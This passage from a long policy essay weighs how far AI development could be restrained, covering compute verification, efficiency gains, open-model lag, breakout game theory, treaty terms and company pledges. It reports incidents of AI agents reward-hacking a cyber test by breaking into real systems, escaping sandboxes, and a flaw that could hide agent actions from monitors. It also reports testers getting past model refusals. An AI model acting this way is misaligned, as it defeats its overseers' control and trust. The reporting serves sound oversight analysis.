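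The plan's supporters call the arrangement "trustless" because neither country would have to rely on the other's good faith. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each country would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. It would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. He is right that the arrangement isn't trustless, but nuclear safeguards also require trust and have still been useful.

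Friedman's objection to the timetable is more serious. He notes that many essential systems don't exist yet, according to the project's own assessment. Core work on physical inspection, the accuracy of reports and large-scale monitoring has not started or is not on track. He gives the plan's target as about 99 per cent of global computing power rather than 98.5 per cent of chips. On either figure, inspectors would need to cover almost the whole world with equipment that is still at an early stage.

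Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects other critics' comparison of the plan to a "global panopticon" and defends chip regulation as a way to stop either country from secretly breaking the deal. A system limited to sites with thousands of specialised chips would leave most people's own computers alone. The critics have a better case about privacy inside those sites. In the imagined inspection, the operator must keep customers' conversations so that inspectors can have them checked later, and customers must rely on the sealed room to keep them secret.

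### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have started to build small parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the hardware engineering firm is building, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A rack is tiny beside a data centre with 100,000 chips, but it is large enough to measure how often results fail to match when no one has cheated, which matters a great deal for the false-alarm problem.

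*Fides*, an open-source project, offers a test version of a tap that computes hashes, for systems that run models but do not train them. According to its developers, Amodo graded about 17 engineering tasks that the tap-and-recalculation approach requires. Only four were active, and Amodo rated most of the others as not started or not on track.

Few people work on verification, and they have little funding. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, initiated a workshop on AI treaty verification that about 40 people attended. Cankaya calls it the first of its kind in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure devices attached to chips, roughly the price of 137 H100 chips. They expected another $2 million to $10 million for a broader set of hardware methods after an announcement in 2025.

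The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington wants the United States to do much more, including building a fully verifiable data centre and setting up research programmes at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues would add a stage between the first pilots and mass production, in which leading security experts, perhaps from the intelligence agencies, try to defeat the equipment.

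## How long could an AI restraint hold as development spreads and gets cheaper?

Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres, but not every office and university that owns a rack of chips. A restraint that relies on counting chips therefore weakens as developers learn to get the same results with fewer chips, and as that knowledge spreads to more people outside the agreement. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem when centrifuges made enrichment plants smaller and easier to hide, but theirs was milder because a bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material.

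### How the ability spreads

Each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third, according to an estimate in MIRI's draft treaty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares how much models improve each year at the same compute with how much they improve when developers add compute. In one estimate, based on Meta's LLaMA models, a year of better methods added 0.30 points of capability, and multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.18. A year of better methods was therefore worth about five times as much compute, or e^(0.30/0.18). The same calculation for LLaMA 2 gives about four. Both figures are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 2 to 10 for the first and 1 to 10 for the second, where 1 would mean no progress.

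Developers can also train one model at several sites. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 6 per cent of the maximum in MIRI's draft. It shows that the method works, but the run was too small to show that it works at the frontier.

A follower can also learn from a rival's finished model. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers itself. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, though the accusation comes from one side in a rivalry. *A Rosetta Stone* excludes distilled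 models from its data, so its efficiency figures don't include what followers save this way.

A limit on large training runs would do little to slow the gains developers make afterwards by fine-tuning a model or adding tools. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques of this kind they surveyed improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

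### How far behind are open models?

All of these gains spread fastest through open-weight models. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put their average lag behind closed models at about three months in October 2025, measured on an index that combines many tests. By May 2026 it was four months, or 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026 he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

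The lag is probably longer for some dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched closed models released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares this with a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing may not have continued, since Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, also found Kimi K3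 well below the newest closed models.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using other groups' data, puts open models' lag in general ability at four to eight months. The true figure could be towards the upper end. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, whose questions developers can't have trained on. But people who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosting companies, and if those companies run the models badly, the private tests exaggerate the lag.

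Having a model's file also doesn't mean being able to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader in Mozilla's comparison. For people with an ordinary gaming computer, the better guide is Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

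A model that lags by half a year can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Built-in refusals don't help much either. The open model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got around the refusals by asking again.

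### A worked example

An Nvidia H100 chip running at roughly 40 per cent of its top 16-bit speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 such chips for 90 days. Suppose chips stay the same and better methods divide the compute needed for the same ability by a constant factor every year. The table shows roughly how many chips would then do the same job in 90 days.

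| Years from now | Compute needed falls 1.35-fold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 1,100 | 540 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 360 | 90 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 120 | 15 |
| 5 | 720 | 13 | 0.4 |

At the threefold rate, within about two years the run needs too few chips for RAND's verification methods, which Baker and colleagues designed for thousands of chips. After five years it needs 13, fewer than the 16 that anyone could keep without monitoring under MIRI's draft. At the sixfold rate, which is within the range in *A Rosetta Stone*, a single chip could by then complete the run in about 37 days.

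Better chips would make the number of chips needed fall faster. If hardware improved 32-fold in ten years, as Moore's law implies, two or three chips would be needed instead of 13.

### Why the fall may be slower

The slowest column comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which questions whether efficiency improves at the same rate for runs of every size. An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, or about 2.7-fold a year. In the 2025 study, the main innovations together gave only about an eightfold gain when tested in small models. The researchers attribute the gap to improvements that help large runs much more than small ones. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold at large scale, but at 10¹⁶ FLOP the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is the rate used in the column.

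This matters because the example applies one rate to a run that keeps shrinking, and a smaller run may benefit less from each new method. *A Rosetta Stone* also suggests that progress could be faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, though it has too little data to test this. Still, 10¹⁶ FLOP is a billion times smaller than the run in the example. The slowest column is better read as a cautious lower bound than as a forecast.

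Restraint might slow progress, since researchers need compute to find out which new methods work. Some abilities may also require a minimum amount of training, however good the methods. The sixfold column assumes a 7,776-fold fall over five years, which nobody has observed, and its last few rows are the least reliable part of the table.

Even at the threefold rate, within about two years a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow training that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP. This would take about 15 months at the sixfold rate and nearly eight years at the slowest rate. To limit developers to what 10²⁴ FLOP allows today, officials would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP over five years at the threefold rate. MIRI's draft doesn't require approval for runs that small. Each reduction would also bring more ordinary computing under inspection, making the rule less popular while it was becoming harder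 to enforce.

### Why a paused leader stays ahead for a while

Open models lag behind companies that are still advancing and that others can learn from. In Gan's model of what happens when the leader stops, a follower country starts six months behind the leading one. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader. Diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. Once the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn from it each month and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. It catches up after 12 months instead of six.

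If the follower's own research speed is constant, the ratio of catch-up time to the original lead is

(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is diffusion divided by own research at the moment the leader halts. With u at 4, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. With u at 1, it lasts a little over eight, and a follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in six.

The logic is sound, but the 12 months is an assumption. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project's judgement and worked backwards to the share of progress that comes from diffusion. The charge against Moonshot, if true, would suggest that this share is substantial. But if Chinese developers depend less on American work than the model assumes, a paused United States would have less time.

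A leader that binds itself alone doesn't have to stop completely. In the model, it can stay ahead by using about 0.86 per cent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But some domestic rules increase the danger when the follower keeps racing. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. In Gan's scenario, such a ceiling raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. These percentages rest on a very pessimistic assumption that the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the leader develops at full speed with no rival. Even so, the result gives governments a reason to check a rule's effects abroad as well as at home.

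### Why the response window shrinks

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a secret research programme launched later has more chips to work with. A follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to overtake the frozen leader. If it cheated after both sides had complied for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who took up to ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

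A country complies if it expects to do no better by cheating. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks out and the other responds too late, and 0.6 if it waits while the other breaks out. If inspectors expose the breach in time, the other country restarts its own research and the cheater gets only 1.0. In terms of the earlier inequality, the gain from cheating, b, is 0.7, and the loss from exposure, c, is 2.2. If cheating carries no internal penalty, the chance of detection in time, p, has to be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent.

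Under this kind of deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would still escape detection about two times in three. At the start, monitoring good enough to give a 32 per cent chance of detection costs each country 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each gains by pausing instead of racing. As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same chance of detection, so the cost rises. It reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.9 months, and would be 1.8 by month 24. Monitoring could still deter a breakout then, but neither country would choose to pay for it.

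| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower, still six months behind, has as much compute as the leader | Never |

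Shared safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. Gan assumes it cuts the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent. That makes cooperating slightly more valuable, so both countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The figure for half-price monitoring reflects the example's time limit rather than a breakdown in cooperation. The pause is due to end after 36 months, and from month 31.8 a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before everyone restarted.

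### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumed all of these inputs and says no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. The months in the table are illustrations, so 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a real agreement would last. When Gan replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with the scenario's own much higher ones, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear exposure.

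Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even briefly, is a decisive loss. Yet in the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The assumption is reasonable if a few months' lead is enough to disable a rival's programme, but if only that final milestone matters, the follower gains little by breaking out and there is much less to deter. Governments would have to judge which is the case, and two rivals might disagree.

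The direction of the result is more reliable than its dates. As long as compute grows while capability stands still, a breakout that starts later will take less time. An agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would prevent this effect, but it would place a heavy burden on everyone who uses chips for other purposes. Better algorithms could still shorten the breakout time, and the model doesn't count progress in methods that continues during the pause.

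Gan leaves out the internal penalty for a breach, k, which a state can raise by binding itself. Suppose k is 0.3, an invented figure, for a government that cheats in secret. The chance of detection would then need to be only about 18 per cent, and the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 to about 3.6 months, nearly as large a reduction as halving the cost of monitoring would bring. Domestic law can therefore help an international agreement last longer, provided that it restrains a government that is cheating in secret.

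### How treaties end

If a pause can't last indefinitely, its members need to know how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys arms-control and environmental treaties and finds none that sets a goal whose achievement would end the whole treaty. Their exit clauses mostly cover a member that wants to leave before the treaty's purpose is achieved.

| Treaty | Term | Notice to leave or end it | What happened |
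|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
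| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

The wording of the exit clause explains little of this record. The Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol have almost identical clauses, but only the Paris Agreement has lost a member. Japan couldn't end the naval treaty before 1936, and it gave notice at the first opportunity. A long minimum term may delay a reluctant state's exit without making it more willing to stay.

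### A five-year term

Finke proposes an agreement for AI that would cap training compute for five years. In that time a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap, covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the members couldn't then agree to those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let the agreement end. The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to study the ozone layer and agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster, Finke would impose the limits first and settle the conditions afterwards.

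It is sensible to leave the conditions until later, because nobody can write good ones yet. One possible condition is that a model resists determined attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke describes a trial in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none of them got past its defences on all ten test questions. When its developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Another possible condition is a period without serious AI accidents. That is easy to check, but a government that wanted to keep the cap could arrange an accident, and a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

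A member could leave early by citing extraordinary events and giving four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the danger that a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so members need to be free to act by the time it is finished. Four months is short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 72 per cent had longer notice periods, and the notice period in MIRI's draft is twelve months.

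A short notice period protects members from outsiders but leaves them less protected from each other. A member could prepare quietly, give notice, and be training again four months later, while the others might have sent their researchers home or turned their chips over to customers. In Gan's example, even a two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, which is a good reason to bring the states that do have a chance into the agreement at the start.

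The five-year term also fits badly with a fixed cap. If efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow by the end of the term what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The limit would already be much looser in effect by the time members discussed whether to relax it. Finke accepts that a cap slows AI without stopping it, so this may be partly intended. But five years is longer than any of the dates in Gan's example, and about as long as the pause in Plan A. Members would need to review the limit and the speed of inspections every few months, not just once at the end.

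### Can a ban that is meant to end become a norm?

An end date works against a norm. As Finke warns, companies that expect the ban to lapse will spend the time collecting chips, data and ideas for when it does. Lobbyists can also plan their campaigns around the date. And reversal becomes much easier domestically, because a government that lets a ban expire doesn't have to repeal anything or explain why it broke its word.

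The best counterexample is the NPT. Some states, including West Germany and Italy, would not accept a permanent commitment in the 1960s, so the treaty had an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. By then most of them had organised their defence and nuclear industries around not having the bomb. The treaty also made renewal fairly easy, since a majority could decide it for everyone. North Korea is still the only member to have announced its withdrawal.

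AI differs on both points. Five years is a fifth of the NPT's first term, and laboratories that are waiting to resume will not reorganise around permanent restraint. Under Finke's proposal, members would also have to agree on what comes next, so a state that wanted the ban to end could refuse to agree, though he suggests that the consent of a chosen group might be enough.

A ban that ends when a condition is met may hold better than one that ends on a set date. The 2015 rule against heritable genome editing works this way. It has no expiry date for anyone to wait for, and it has survived one notorious breach. In AI, the lasting norm might be that nobody trains a more powerful system before showing others that it is safe. States could raise or lower the compute limit many times without abandoning that norm.

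To support such a norm, an agreement would need to continue by default until its members agreed that the condition had been met. States would find that harder to accept than an agreement with a five-year term. A government that doubts the danger would worry that the condition might never be met, or that a rival would always find a reason to say it hadn't been.

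## What promises about dangerous AI have been made, and have they been kept?

No government has accepted a limit on AI development like the one Finke proposes. States have promised only to restrict some uses of AI, especially in nuclear weapons. Companies have promised to hold back development itself, but they have since loosened most of those promises.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In a joint paper for the NPT review conference of August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Britain had made a similar promise in a defence policy paper that June, and the United States repeated its promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October.

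Because the promise includes the word "informing," it covers the warnings and options that reach a president as well as the order to fire.

In February 2023 the United States put the same rule into a declaration on military AI that it invited other states to join. It dropped the rule from the final version that November, and more than fifty states have endorsed that version. American policy stayed the same, but the United States gave up a chance to turn a promise by three states into a wider norm.

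In May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to match the 2022 promise. China partly did so on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, but they did not sign a joint text. The wording is also narrower than in the 2022 promise, because it covers the decision but not the information behind it.

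Nobody has reported a breach of these promises, but no outsider could easily detect one. Keeping them has probably required little sacrifice so far, since few leaders want a machine to start a nuclear war for them. But the temptation to automate is real. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to make sure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, though it still kept officers in the launch chain.

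### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump's administration now calls "super intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel doesn't limit either country's AI, but it might stop one government from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack.

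Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would be useful for any later agreement because it would need tests that both countries accept.

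Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in several ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. These are different promises. If a general approved an attack and a drone then picked its own targets, that would break the first version but not the last.

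VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. That day, however, the leaders and President Vladimir Putin reaffirmed in a written joint declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). China's account of the AI discussion is vaguer than Bessent's. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. That summary doesn't mention military decisions.

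Schelling argued that a party can pledge its reputation only if the pledge is public. Here the only public record is one government's account of a conversation, which the other government could deny without contradicting anything it has published. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomes the understanding but told VOA that the two countries need to define which decisions humans must make. Otherwise, he expects commanders under wartime pressure to come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

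American law doesn't yet fill the gap. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability in the armed forces' use of AI, but Congress has passed neither, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command wouldn't necessarily breach the understanding, but it will create more situations in which someone has to decide what the understanding allows.

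### Neither government will slow down

Bessent said that the agreement on military AI would not affect the race for the most capable systems, in which the United States "must stay ahead". He argued that frontier American laboratories are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. After the summit, Frudd reports, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and moderate safety rules, but only if they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. In Shenzhen he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has said that dialogue with China must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

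China talks more readily about international rules but has not offered to slow down either. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI agents and devices through most of the economy by 2027. The two governments have therefore agreed on something that does not slow AI progress in either country, which is probably why they could agree on it.

### Restraint by statute

The European Union has restricted AI by law, though mostly to guard against other dangers. Its AI Act, as passed in 2024, bans eight practices, including scoring citizens on their social behaviour, manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, and collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Loosening them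 would require the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

That makes the bans much harder to undo than anything Trump and Xi have agreed. But European governments gave up only a few uses of AI that they and their companies could easily do without. None of the bans limits how capable a model may be, and the act exempts military, defence and national security uses.

A bill in the US Congress would go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses humans in most fields of thought or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version would also temporarily pause work on systems trained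 with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train or modify such a system, or deploy one not already released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

The threshold is ten times the maximum in MIRI's draft treaty. The head of the new department would adjust it every year, so it could account for better algorithms, which a fixed cap can't. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve a company that broke the law. The bill calls this the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The United States would bind itself first, and the bill would also require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

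If passed, the bill to ban artificial superintelligence would be the closest thing in AI to a self-binding norm, because a later government would need another act of Congress to repeal it. In September, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants the ban and the pause at the top of the party's agenda.

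The bill is still in committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Not all Democrats support the bill, and its sponsors come from the party's progressive wing.

### Google's promise about weapons

Google made one of the first well-known promises by a technology company to limit its AI. In 2018 thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

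In February 2025 Google removed both promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by pointing to competition between countries for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security.

The promise lasted six years and eight months, mainly because breaking it would have angered Google's staff, who could leave for a competitor. By 2025 that threat had probably weakened. In April 2024 the company had fired about fifty people after protests over a cloud contract with Israel. In the earlier inequality, b had risen because military work had become more valuable, while k had fallen. Nobody outside the company had a right to object when it dropped the promise.

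### Promises to pause

Other companies made promises about development itself, which Karnofsky (2024) calls if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. The company promises that if a model reaches a stated dangerous ability, it will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, thought it could appeal both to people who expected the danger soon and to people who didn't, since the second group would expect the commitments to require little more than some tests.

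Three leading companies had published such policies by September 2024, but their commitments varied in strength. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment as needed to meet its own safety standards. OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that still rated Critical after protective measures. Google DeepMind said only that it would put a model on hold or take additional steps. These three and thirteen other companies had also announced that they would adopt similar frameworks by early 2025.

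In April 2025, OpenAI changed its rule to require sufficient safeguards while developing a model at the Critical level, instead of automatically stopping work on it. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI was following this 2025 rule when it released GPT-6 Astra. Whether the release would have broken the earlier rule depends on how OpenAI would have rated the model with its protections in place.

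Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

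That argument is serious, and in Gan's model a leader that stops alone can lose its lead. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the promise in September 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are close. The new version would apply mainly when Anthropic would lose little by pausing.

### The training pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some work in 2026, but in response to accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for solving problems, on models meant for release. OpenAI's largest planned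 run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic took similar steps after its model Claude got into three organisations' real systems during tests. In August, the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused some riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (sealed spaces for testing models) and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, restricted internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training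 after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had found no easy way in the exercise for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study AI risks, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

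These pauses show that a leading company can stop quickly and will sometimes do so without a regulator's order. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss. The eleven-day pause was about an eighth as long as the 93-day lag that Raschka estimated between one leading open model and the frontier. OpenAI also decided by itself when it was safe to resume, and competitors had no duty to wait.

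### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators were meant to address this lack of outside checks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would start without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

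Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, and on 15 October it said it had begun giving METR employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons. The company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders who have seen the evidence can publish their conclusions instead.

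Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and model design details. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, but it can ask for redactions in categories set in advance.

So far Anthropic has come close to doing what it promised, but critics doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators opposed such arrangements in an open letter. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has acknowledged its staff's strong social ties to people at AI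 companies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This is the main way METR differs from a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss.

OpenAI's first arrangements are narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its project will last six weeks. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

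Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, told NPR that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messaging system and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement.

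Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, at least for this first phase, since an employee would have far more freedom to ask questions than the evaluators do. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had fired, thinks the company is quietly retreating from the promise. Under the terms, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, which is a valuable protection. Nuclear inspectors have a similar power when they report that a state has denied them access.

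### The White House accord

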